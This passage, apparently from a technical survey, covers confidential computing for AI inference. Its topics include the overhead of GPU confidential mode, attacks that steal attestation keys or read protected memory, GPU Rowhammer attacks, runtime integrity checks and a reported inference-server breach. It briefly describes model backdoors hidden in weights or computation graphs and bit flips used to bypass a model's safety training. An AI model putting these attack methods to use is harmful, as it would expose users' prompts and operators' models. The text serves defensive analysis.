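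Encrypting traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software can't remove. The slowdown is greatest while the engine reads the prompt, so it reduces the output rate more when answers are short. The eight-GPU server's output rate fell by 14.4% with 256-token answers and by about 3% with 2,048-token answers. Training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer in most configurations.

Schambach and colleagues' figures look worse partly because of how they calculate the change in throughput. The delay between tokens grew by 73.9% at the smallest batch size and 35.2% at the largest, close to the changes they report for throughput. Their throughput percentages therefore probably show how much faster the unprotected server was. Measured as the share of output lost, they would be about 39% and 26%. The model was also small, so each step was short and fixed overhead made up a large part of it. The wait for the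 first token grew by 38.3% with short prompts and 11.2% with long ones.

*OpenPcc* found that confidential mode increased the median wait for a first token by 6.73%, and by 28.9% in the worst case, a single short prompt. These figures may understate the slowdown, because requests to both the confidential and unprotected servers went through the same gateway, which slowed the unprotected server considerably at large batch sizes.

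Confidential mode will probably reduce output by 1–8% for a large model on a well-configured Blackwell server. An operator who turns it on without checking the engine's version and settings could lose a third of the server's output.

The attestation itself took 2.03 seconds in *OpenPcc*'s test, or 3.3 seconds the first time. If *N* requests share one attestation, the average time added to each is 2,032/*N* + 1.53 milliseconds, where the 1.53 milliseconds is for the client's own checks. For 100 requests, this is about 22 milliseconds each. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for attestation, but their verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks because the hardware was a pre-production model.

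Confidential mode slows loading too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second in this mode, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. At those speeds, the 59 GiB model on Senges's server would take 6 to 18 seconds to copy instead of just over one. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so a model that spans several machines has to send its data through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model down.

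## Attacks on the hardware behind attestation

Attestation works only if the chip's signing key stays secret and outsiders can't read the protected memory. In 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the signing key and read protected memory on recent Intel servers. They also read secrets from protected memory on recent AMD servers. In 2026, another team extracted the root secret of an older AMD chip using only software.

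### What an attacker gains

Someone who steals an attestation key can write a report with any measurements, add the verifier's nonce and the thief's own public key, and sign it. The verifier accepts the report because the signature is valid and the hashes match the expected ones. The key server then releases the key to the weights, and users send their prompts to an unprotected machine. Reproducible builds and proofs about the code don't help, because the machine isn't running the approved code. The thief can do all this from their own machine, without physical access to the operator's.

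An attacker who can read a machine's memory gets only what is on that machine, but that can include prompts, weights on their way to the GPU and the private key of the encrypted session. The attestation report is still accurate, since the approved software is running. An attacker who can also write to the memory can change that software after the measurement.

A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode. The verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. Someone who can forge the CPU's report can therefore present a GPU report from another computer. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, used this attack on dstack, the software on which Yang and colleagues built their pod design. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model application without a TEE.

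### Tapping the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, and a CPU with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it there. The 2025 attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces two of them to the same weakness. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. These made-up values show the difference:

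| Data written to one address | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 8c41 | 8c41 |
| ffff | 31d7 | 31d7 |
| 0000 again | 8c41 | e60b |

If the encryption is deterministic, an observer can tell when an earlier value returns. If the data can take only a few values, the observer can build a dictionary from ciphertext to data without breaking the encryption. Signing software is vulnerable because it uses a secret number to choose entries from a small table. Anyone who works out that number for one signature can calculate the private key.

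Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

The table below summarises the three attacks. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module.

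| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | under €50 | on Intel, reading and writing of protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | up to about $1,000 | attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine |

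All three attacks need physical access to the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement would stop a visitor who has only physical access, but not the server's owner, who already controls the kernel.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM changes the signals so that two addresses map to the same memory location, which lets the attacker access protected data through an unprotected address. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

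In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already spied on a memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, but Chuang and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for such a set-up. They built theirs more cheaply from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. The Intel machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", so even a strict client would have accepted it. SGX and TDX depend on the same certification key, so stealing it let them forge attestation reports for both.

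The vendors don't dispute the results. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that its memory encryption was not designed to stop such attacks, and said it would not issue a CVE. It recommends an integrity-checking mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode doesn't hide repeated ciphertext, so it doesn't stop TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that this later attack affects 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and maintains the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

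### Stealing AMD's root secret with software

The most important attack of 2026 needs no physical access. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key so that a break-in through old firmware can't compromise newer versions. The chip starts from a root secret *R*, stored in tiny one-time switches called fuses. For firmware version *v*, it applies a hash function H to the secret 255 − *v* times:

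T(*v*) = H(H(… H(*R*) …))

It then derives the signing key from T(*v*) and similar values for the other firmware layers. Computing T(20) from *R* takes 235 hashes, and computing T(19) takes 236. Firmware that has T(20) can therefore compute T(19) with one more hash, but firmware that has only T(19) can't compute T(20). Anyone who knows *R* can compute every value.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted *R* from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor, using a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the secret fuses but not writes, and used this to recover the secret. The attacker needs root on the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which a remote management interface can provide. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this access.

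With *R*, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version. This defeats the safer check that Meta adopted, in which WhatsApp reads the patch level from AMD's certificate instead of the report. On a Milan chip, the attacker could produce the signing key that matches the newest certificate. Meta's list of authorised chips would still exclude a Milan server that the attacker bought, but not a compromised server whose chip is on the list.

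AMD published a security brief about the first step in May 2026. It told Shen and Qin that the second step required no action because the attack depends on an already disclosed flaw. This answer is weak because separate keys for each version are meant to keep newer versions safe after someone breaks older firmware, and on Milan they fail to do that. The vulnerable startup code is permanent, so an attacker can always return to it. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, so their result doesn't show that newer EPYC chips have the same weakness.

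Other recent software attacks on SEV-SNP were easier to repair. Shen and Qin list several that exploited interrupts, faulty processor instructions or the signature check on microcode, the low-level code inside the CPU. AMD fixed flaws in its firmware and microcode with updates that raise the reported version number, so clients can reject machines that lack the updates.

### Looking inside NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

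Outsiders know less about the GPU's half of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives three reasons. NVIDIA publishes overviews but few specifications, most of the relevant code is closed, and the design is complicated because NVIDIA added protection to many older ways of moving data instead of replacing them.

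Gu and colleagues based their analysis on the parts of the system they could observe. They attached an H100 GPU to an AMD confidential virtual machine and modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to record its exchanges with the GPU. They loaded altered libraries to observe the closed software from outside, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They also acted as a malicious host, scanning the GPU's control registers and reading the memory that the GPU and virtual machine use to exchange data.

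Much of the protection held up. In confidential mode, only 1,042 of about 4.2 million register positions returned a non-zero value, though NVIDIA doesn't document what all of those are for. The driver and GPU agree on 44 keys for data that crosses between them. The weaknesses were mostly in the information around the encrypted data:

| Path between CPU and GPU | What a malicious host can see or change |
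|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Readable headers and queue positions; changing the positions could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
| Memory fault reports | When a new fault occurs |
| Shared CPU–GPU address space | Unprotected queue data and completion signals during setup |
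| Erasing GPU memory | Readable commands and alterable completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Signatures limit the damage in some of these cases. For example, the GPU should reject an altered erase command, even though the host can read the original. Gu and colleagues did not recover weights or prompts through any of these weaknesses. But they could only reason about what NVIDIA ought to be doing on the CUDA path, which carries the model and its data.

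The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the exposed queue data, but they do not mention a reply. Newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory, whereas an earlier version reused another channel's key. It is unclear whether the researchers' report prompted this change.

The security firm CENSUS had the same problem in its evaluation. Attestation worked as expected, but CENSUS could not independently verify the firmware that attestation depends on.

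*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM and Ohio State study, supports Meta's account that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory during use. To tap that memory, an attacker would have to open the GPU's package, which could easily destroy the chip.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid describe, but this doesn't protect the CPU's memory bus. On the H100 generation, a customer could use a single GPU in confidential mode, but had to take the whole group to use several connected GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that a Blackwell B300 server can divide its GPUs among several confidential customers, while the host manages the switches that connect them. A customer can't yet attest the program that manages those switches or the routes it has set, and so has to trust the host's configuration.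 Encryption should limit what a misrouted message reveals.

### What encrypted systems still reveal

Some attacks don't need a key or an interposer. A host that can read the ciphertext in memory can use software to look for repeated values. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights this way. AMD's newest chips stop the host's software from reading the ciphertext, but TEE.fail got around this by reading the ciphertext from the bus. The host may also learn something from the CPU's performance counters, its power use or the order in which a program accesses memory addresses.

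Network encryption hides the text of an answer but not the size or timing of its packets. If the server sends each token in its own message, an observer can estimate the tokens' lengths. A shared KV cache also leaks information, because the first token arrives sooner when the cache already holds the beginning of a prompt. A client can therefore guess at another user's text, send the guess as a prompt, and see whether the answer comes back faster. Padding the packets and separating users' caches prevent most of this leakage but use more bandwidth and repeat some computation.

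### Who controls the building

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case, because they stated the limits of their products before these attacks appeared, and memory encryption still protects customers from a hacked host or an administrator working remotely. Large cloud providers also guard their data centres, and few people can open a server there unnoticed. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the threat models for confidential computing, meaning the attacks it is supposed to withstand, have always excluded physical attacks.

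Critics answer that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of how someone might get access in a guarded data centre. A company that promises it can't read its users' prompts also owns the servers and employs the guards, so it can open the machines at any time.

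The vendors' threat models are also inconsistent. Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA's includes an attacker who taps the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Intel's and AMD's exclude an attacker who taps the connection between the CPU and its memory in the same server. Because the GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine for its setup and keys, the weaker guarantee applies to the whole system.

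The vendors are right that they never promised more, but a data centre's guards protect only the machines inside it. If a client accepts any genuine chip, as WhatsApp's once did, an attacker can fool it with a key taken from a server at home. Relying on guarded data centres therefore makes sense only if the client can check that the chip belongs to one. Even then, attestation on these servers can't prove to users that the operator hasn't tampered with the hardware.

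### Updates and revocation

Firmware updates can fix firmware flaws, but they can't change how existing chips encrypt memory. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change this either. New chips could bring back encryption that varies with each write, but designers would have to make it work for a terabyte of memory without the overhead that led Intel to drop it. Fixing Milan's fuses also requires new hardware. Until an operator replaces the affected chips, the safest policy is to refuse their attestation reports for anything valuable.

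A vendor can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has been stolen, but only if it learns of the theft. KU Leuven warns that the Battering RAM attack can be carried out without leaving a trace, and a careful thief has no reason to reveal that they have the key. Revoking every certificate for an affected chip model would be more thorough, but it would also shut out all the honest customers who use it.

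### Proving where a machine is

Several schemes let a client check who is responsible for a particular chip. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one of the simplest:

1. The organisation reads the chip's unique identifier from evidence that the vendor has signed.
2. It puts the identifier in a certificate and signs it with its own key.
3. The client carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier there matches the one in the organisation's certificate.
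4. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects tampering, it revokes the certificate without waiting for the vendor.

A key stolen from a server at the attacker's home fails the extra check, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a chip the organisation never registered. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator, since no production hardware was available.

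| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | any organisation, for Intel, AMD and Arm chips | clients must trust its physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | the machine's owner | Intel chips only |
| AMD's VLEK | a cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD chips only, and intended for cloud providers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | a cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual version of one | 300 to 550 ms per report, and another component to trust |
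| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several independent organisations, by majority vote | expensive checks and a shared registry |

Intel is trying to standardize its signed statements of platform ownership. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) proposes a draft format for them. AMD's scheme helps less on Milan chips because, according to Shen and Qin, the chip receives the provider's key through a channel protected by the key they learned to derive.

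Most of these schemes prove a machine's connection to an organisation but not its physical location. A machine that leaves the building keeps its certificate until someone revokes it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising a GPU by small differences in its memory timing and tying it to a location on the network. The method is meant for GPUs without hardware attestation, so it would complement the schemes above.

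The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to answering the critics, because outsiders vouch for the operator's machines. According to Sakurai, its methods include visits by members and radio tags that show tampering. Sakurai considers this too costly and prefers to let each organisation certify its own machines. Self-certification is enough for a bank that wants to recognise its own servers, but outside checks are worth the cost for users who need protection from the operator.

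### Making tampering harder, or trusting the CPU less

An attacker has to open the server to fit an interposer, so seals and sensors can help. A sensor could cut the power and erase the session keys when someone lifts the lid. But if the operator installs the sensors and reads their alarms, the sensors protect against thieves and dishonest staff more than against the operator. To guard against the operator, an outside inspector would need to apply the seals and come back to check them. Putting the memory inside the processor's package, as GPUs do, is a stronger defense because there is no slot to tap.

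Another approach is to remove the CPU from the trusted computing base (TCB). Today the confidential virtual machine holds the data before sending it to the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues treat any compromise of the virtual machine as a compromise of the GPU too. The GPU would instead attest itself directly to the client and hold the private key for the encrypted session. The client could convert the prompt into token numbers and encrypt them for the GPU, and the model owner could encrypt the weights the same way. The CPU would then relay ciphertext it could not decrypt, and tapping its memory would reveal little beyond the size and timing of the data.

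This would require the GPU to do work that the CPU does now, including checking requests and keeping users' sessions apart. Outside researchers can't easily build it because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. For the same reason, Graviton, an early research design that changed how NVIDIA GPUs process commands, was only ever emulated. Users would also have to put more trust in the GPU's firmware, which CENSUS could not verify, so they would have good reason to prefer this design only after NVIDIA opened that firmware to inspection.

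## Integrity checks while the system is running

An attestation report lists what a machine loaded at launch. If an attacker takes over the inference engine an hour later, the launch measurements stay the same, and a client that asks for a fresh report gets the same values with a new signature. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) call this the attestation gap in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. Their draft, which the American research organisation MITRE wrote with two security companies, describes how to keep checking a confidential virtual machine while it runs. Most of the checks are ordinary Linux features that also work without a trusted execution environment (TEE). Each check covers one thing, such as the files on disk or the kernel's tables, so an attacker who doesn't change that thing can get past it.

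### Checking files as the machine uses them

Linux's dm-verity checks a read-only disk one block at a time, using the same kind of hash tree as Yang and colleagues' system. A block is usually 4,096 bytes and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 hashes and each level of the tree is 1/128 the size of the one below. A terabyte of data has about 244 million blocks and needs four levels of hashes, which take up about 8 GB. When the kernel checks a block, it skips any part of the tree it has already verified. If the block has changed, the read fails, and operators can also set the machine to restart.

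A related feature, fs-verity, protects individual files on a disk that is otherwise writable. This suits weights that the server downloads after startup. Nobody can change the contents of a protected file, but root can replace the whole file, so the server still has to compare the file's hash with an approved value.

Both features check data as it is read from disk into memory. They don't check it again after that, and an engine's weights are in GPU memory nearly all the time.

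Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file before the kernel runs it as a program, loads it as a shared library or inserts it as a kernel module. In measurement mode, IMA logs the hash and lets the file load. In appraisal mode, it compares the hash with a signed value and blocks the file if they differ. Appraisal is practical on an inference server because the server needs few programs and they rarely change. A log entry for an unknown program is also good evidence of a break-in.

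An intruder would trigger IMA by copying a hacking tool onto the server and starting it, but not by running code inside the existing engine process, because the kernel then opens no new program file.

### Protecting the kernel and the path of execution

All these checks run in the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can turn them off. Root normally has several ways to change a running kernel, such as loading a module or starting a second kernel in place of the first. Linux's lockdown mode blocks these unless the new code has a valid signature. A stricter setting also stops root from reading the kernel's memory, but it disables some tracing functions that security monitors rely on. Neither setting protects against flaws in signed drivers, such as NVIDIA's large GPU driver.

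A monitor can also look for changes to the kernel. The system-call table holds the address of the kernel function that handles each system call, and malware can redirect a call by changing one entry. Spina and colleagues recommend hashing this table and a similar one for interrupts, and comparing the loaded modules with an approved list. They acknowledge that these checks miss an attacker who redirects functions through the kernel's tracing features, which leaves the tables intact. A thorough monitor also has to list the active tracing hooks.

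Control-flow integrity (CFI) guards against attackers who corrupt a program's memory to make it jump to the wrong place. Many programs look up a function's address while running and then call it. With CFI, the compiler adds code before each such call to check that the address belongs to a function of the expected kind. Recent processors can also keep a protected second copy of return addresses, called a shadow stack, and stop the program if the two copies differ. This makes it much harder for attackers to chain gadgets, which are short fragments of existing code that they reuse.

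CFI is useful in compiled code such as media decoders and llama.cpp. It would not have stopped attacks on the LMCache flaw, because a pickle decoder is meant to call the functions named in a message, so every jump was legitimate. Some attacks change only a program's data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator, and Spina and colleagues say their framework cannot detect them.

### Repeating the attestation

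A remote client can learn about events after startup only if the machine records them somewhere that the hardware will sign. Intel TDX has four runtime measurement registers, which software can extend at any time, for example with each new IMA entry. AMD's SEV-SNP has none, so AMD systems can use a virtual security chip that runs inside the virtual machine with more privileges than the guest's kernel. An intruder who takes over the kernel can't remove earlier entries but can stop the kernel from adding new ones, so the record is reliable only up to the takeover.

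Spina and colleagues combine these pieces into a cycle:

1. A collector inside the virtual machine gathers evidence about the platform (the hardware's report and firmware versions), the software image (hashes and signatures of the kernel, containers and model) and current behaviour.
2. An appraiser, also inside the TEE, compares the evidence with reference values and gives a verdict of PASS, ALERT or FAIL.
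3. A publisher signs the verdict together with a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can present an old PASS as new.
4. The organisation's policy server receives the verdict and acts on it.

The cycle for behavioural evidence repeats every 60 seconds by default. This evidence covers the kernel checks, new IMA entries, every new process, every outgoing connection and the pattern of system calls. An operator who hears of a new attack can also request an immediate check. While the operator is still learning what is normal, unusual behaviour raises an ALERT and the server keeps running. A FAIL at any level withdraws trust at once. Sending nothing for two intervals also counts as a FAIL, so an intruder gains little by killing the collector.

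After a FAIL, the key service withdraws the server's keys and the operator replaces the whole machine instead of repairing it. The draft describes a workload without its keys as effectively inert, which is true of a program that fetches a key for every job. But an inference engine decrypts its weights once and keeps them in memory, so its operator also has to cut the network connection and shut the machine down.

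A 60-second interval between checks is short enough to interrupt a theft of weights. If outgoing traffic is capped at 10 Mbit/s, an intruder can copy only 75 MB in that time. But 75 MB holds nearly 19 million tokens of text at four bytes each, so the intruder could take many prompts before the first failed check. Rules that act immediately, such as IMA appraisal or a ban on outgoing connections, protect prompts better.

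Spina and colleagues put the appraiser inside the TEE so that raw evidence, such as the layout of the kernel's memory, never leaves it. Checking the kernel can also mean reading gigabytes of memory, which would be impractical to send elsewhere every minute. But an intruder who controls the guest's kernel may control the appraiser too. The draft allows the appraiser to run in a neighbouring container or at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. Running it at the higher privilege level is much safer, because a container depends on the kernel that the appraiser is supposed to check.

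### Code that the server creates as it runs

IMA works best on compiled programs and fixed files. Spina and colleagues warn that it may miss scripts and code generated at runtime, which make up much of a typical inference engine.

When vLLM starts, the kernel measures the Python interpreter. Python then opens the engine's source files for reading, as it would any text document. An operator can tell IMA to measure every file the server reads, but the log then fills up with ordinary data. Python also saves a compiled copy of each source file and runs the copy if it looks up to date, so hashing only the source can miss a change. Putting the whole installation on a dm-verity disk solves both problems, since dm-verity checks every block whatever it contains.

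Checking files on disk misses code that exists only in memory. A Python program can build new code from text or replace one of its own functions while it runs, and legitimate libraries do both. The interpreter's memory also changes constantly in normal operation, so there is no fixed hash to compare it with.

GPU kernels raise a different problem because Triton compiles them on the server, for the GPU and data sizes it finds there. It can also time several versions and keep the fastest, so two identical servers may end up with different binaries that no single reference value matches. NVIDIA's driver may then translate the result into the GPU's own instructions. Operators can avoid most of this by compiling the kernels in advance, measuring the saved copies and forbidding further compilation, but an input of an unexpected size may then fail or run slowly. Meta's service for WhatsApp already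 checks a cache of compiled kernels before using it.

Measuring the saved kernels doesn't protect the copy in GPU memory. In the GPUBreach attack, Lin and colleagues changed a single branch in the code of NVIDIA's matrix library after it had loaded. This reduced the accuracy of PyTorch models from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights and the library file on disk were intact, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout.

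### Weights on disk and in memory

Checking the weights starts with their files. *BadEngram* (2026), which shows how to hide a backdoor in models that have a separate memory component, also provides a simple defence. The model's publisher signs a manifest that names the approved version and lists a hash for every weight file. Before loading the model, a checker verifies the signature, hashes each file, and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or altered. In a test on a full production model, the checker accepted the original and identified exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had replaced. Hashing only the memory table would have missed the attack, because the table was unchanged. The check can't detect a backdoor that was in the model when the publisher signed the manifest, or a change made after loading.

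Some model files also describe the computation. An ONNX file, for instance, contains a graph of the operations that connect the weights. *ShadowLogic* (2025) puts its backdoor in that graph, so a checksum of the weights alone still matches. The manifest therefore has to cover everything the engine loads, including the graph, the tokenizer and the chat template.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU takes several minutes. Spina and colleagues suggest relying instead on authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little time. It isn't quite equivalent to hashing, although they consider it so. Successful decryption proves that someone with the key produced the file, so an outdated model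 encrypted with the same key would also pass. Recording a hash of the weights as evidence, which they also recommend, lets the verifier distinguish the outdated model from the current one.

*Sentry* (2025), which is unrelated to gVisor's component of the same name, uses the GPU to hash the copy of the model in GPU memory. One version first gathers all the layers into a single block, which needs twice the model's memory. Inference servers seldom have that much to spare, because the KV cache takes up the rest. The other version hashes each layer in place and then combines the results. Just reading the 59 GiB model on Senges's server would take about 0.09 seconds at 700 GB per second, the paper's figure for modern GPU memory. Computing the hashes takes longer and competes with users' requests, but checking all the weights every few minutes looks feasible.

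The result is only as trustworthy as the program that computes it. An attacker who controls the driver could replace the hashing program with one that returns the expected value. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* therefore proposes that the hardware attest to the hashing as well.

An attacker could also change a weight and restore it between periodic checks. *SILK* (2026) proposes checking data every time it moves between memory and the processor. Each piece carries a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Larger pieces need fewer codes, but the chip has to read more data before it can confirm any of it. *SILK* saves space by storing check bits in the least significant bits of the weights. It is a design for accelerator chips, so operators can't add it to their existing GPUs.

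Checking a random sample of blocks is cheaper than hashing them all. If a fraction *f* of the blocks has changed, the chance that *k* independent samples include at least one changed block is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of blocks changed | Chance that 1,000 samples find one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Sampling therefore works well if someone has swapped in a different model, which changes nearly every block, but it is almost useless against a small targeted change. A checker would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of finding one changed block in a million. Hashing every block once would take a third of the work and be certain to find it.

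None of these methods covers the KV cache, which changes with every request. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) simulates single-bit errors in cache blocks that several requests share, and proposes an integrity check for them. Shared blocks are a sensible place to start, because an error in one can affect every request that reuses it.

### Deliberate bit flips on GPUs

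Changing one bit of one weight can ruin a model. Many engines store weights as 16-bit numbers with one sign bit, five exponent bits that set the scale, and ten bits for the digits. In a typical small weight the top exponent bit is 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. Changing the last digit bit, however, alters the weight by at most 0.1%.

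Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card. They attacked an RTX A6000 workstation card with its error-correcting memory (ECC) off. Hammering four memory banks for 30 hours each flipped eight bits in total. They then shared the card with a victim running an image-recognition model, and got the system to place the model's weights on a memory cell they knew would flip.

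The experiment covered five models, with 50 placements for each, and took about half an hour per model. The most damaging bit flips hit the top exponent bit and cut one model's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. After eight placements, the models had lost, on average, more than 99% of their original accuracy. Flips in the mantissa bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory.

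Language models are vulnerable too. *SBFA* (2025) cites an attack in which 3 to 10 flips caused large drops in the accuracy of models with 8-bit weights. The KV-cache paper lists another, PrisonBreak, that used flips in GPU memory to bypass a model's safety training. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a model generate text endlessly by changing the part that decides which of its specialised sub-networks handles each token. Many such studies only simulate the flips and assume that the attacker can choose any bit. A real attacker can flip only the cells that happen to be weak, and the eight weak cells in four banks gave an attacker few bits to choose from.

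In 2026 the number of usable cells rose enormously. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, concentrated the hammering on the rows next to their target, where earlier attacks had spent much of it on decoys. These are the results with ECC off:

| Attack | GPU | Flipped bits per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

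With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence. On these cards, ECC appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but three can look like a single error in a different bit. The card then flips that correct bit as well and continues with the wrong data.

On an A6000 with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers could cause about one an hour, which would put a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Running GPU programs continue for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects such an error. In that time, the researchers' program could use corrupted memory addresses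 to become root on the host if the IOMMU was off. The undetected error let them become root even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

ECC is still worth turning on because it defeats the earlier attacks and turns most double flips into crashes. Operators should also keep the IOMMU on, but neither setting makes it safe to run strangers' code on these cards. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. OSG (2026), which circulated NVIDIA's guidance to its security contacts, notes that GPUThor has no CVE number, so a scanner that searches for known flaws may not flag an affected machine. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the attack code.

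GPUThor caused no bit flips on the server GPUs with stacked memory or the newer workstation cards that the researchers tried. Confidential mode also gives each GPU to one customer at a time, so another customer can't hammer the victim's memory. But this doesn't stop an intruder who is already running code inside the victim's virtual machine.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI sells private inference on machines with TEEs, and customers can check attestations before sending prompts. On 8 November 2026 an intruder had access to one of its inference servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, the intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on that server, then moved from it to other parts of the company's infrastructure.

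The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some plan and balance details for about 100 users from a system behind a discontinued chat product. They also obtained the chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older installation that didn't use TEEs. Logs exposed two cloud customers' access keys. On the inference server, the intruder could have watched requests as the engine processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored chats or uploaded files. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) likewise reports that the intruder could have viewed confidential requests, without confirming that they did.

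Launch attestation could not have prevented this. The intruder's code ran inside the TEE, as part of a program that was supposed to read the prompts. The measurements correctly identified SGLang, which contained the flaw, so even a new attestation during the intrusion would have been valid.

NEAR AI has not named the type of flaw or listed the runtime checks it had in place. The likely effect of each check therefore depends on what the intruder did:

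| Check | Likely effect on an intrusion of this kind |
|---|---|
| dm-verity and fs-verity | none, unless the intruder changed protected files |
| IMA appraisal | blocks new compiled programs, but not code inside the engine's process |
| Control-flow integrity | helps only if the flaw involved corrupted memory |
| Alerts on new processes | reveal a shell or tool that the engine never normally starts |
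| A short list of allowed connections | blocks or reveals the move to other internal systems |
| Attestation every 60 seconds | shortens the intrusion if another check detects it |

Limiting connections would probably have helped most. An engine needs to reach only its own API server, not a chat product's account system, and blocking other connections doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. But no check in the table would reliably have stopped the intruder from reading prompts already in the engine's memory. NEAR AI needed an engine without the flaw to prevent that, or separate engines for different customers to limit how many were exposed.

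Planted secrets can reveal leaks that these checks miss. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. The method works however the prompt leaked, but it detects a leak only if someone tries to use the stolen secret.

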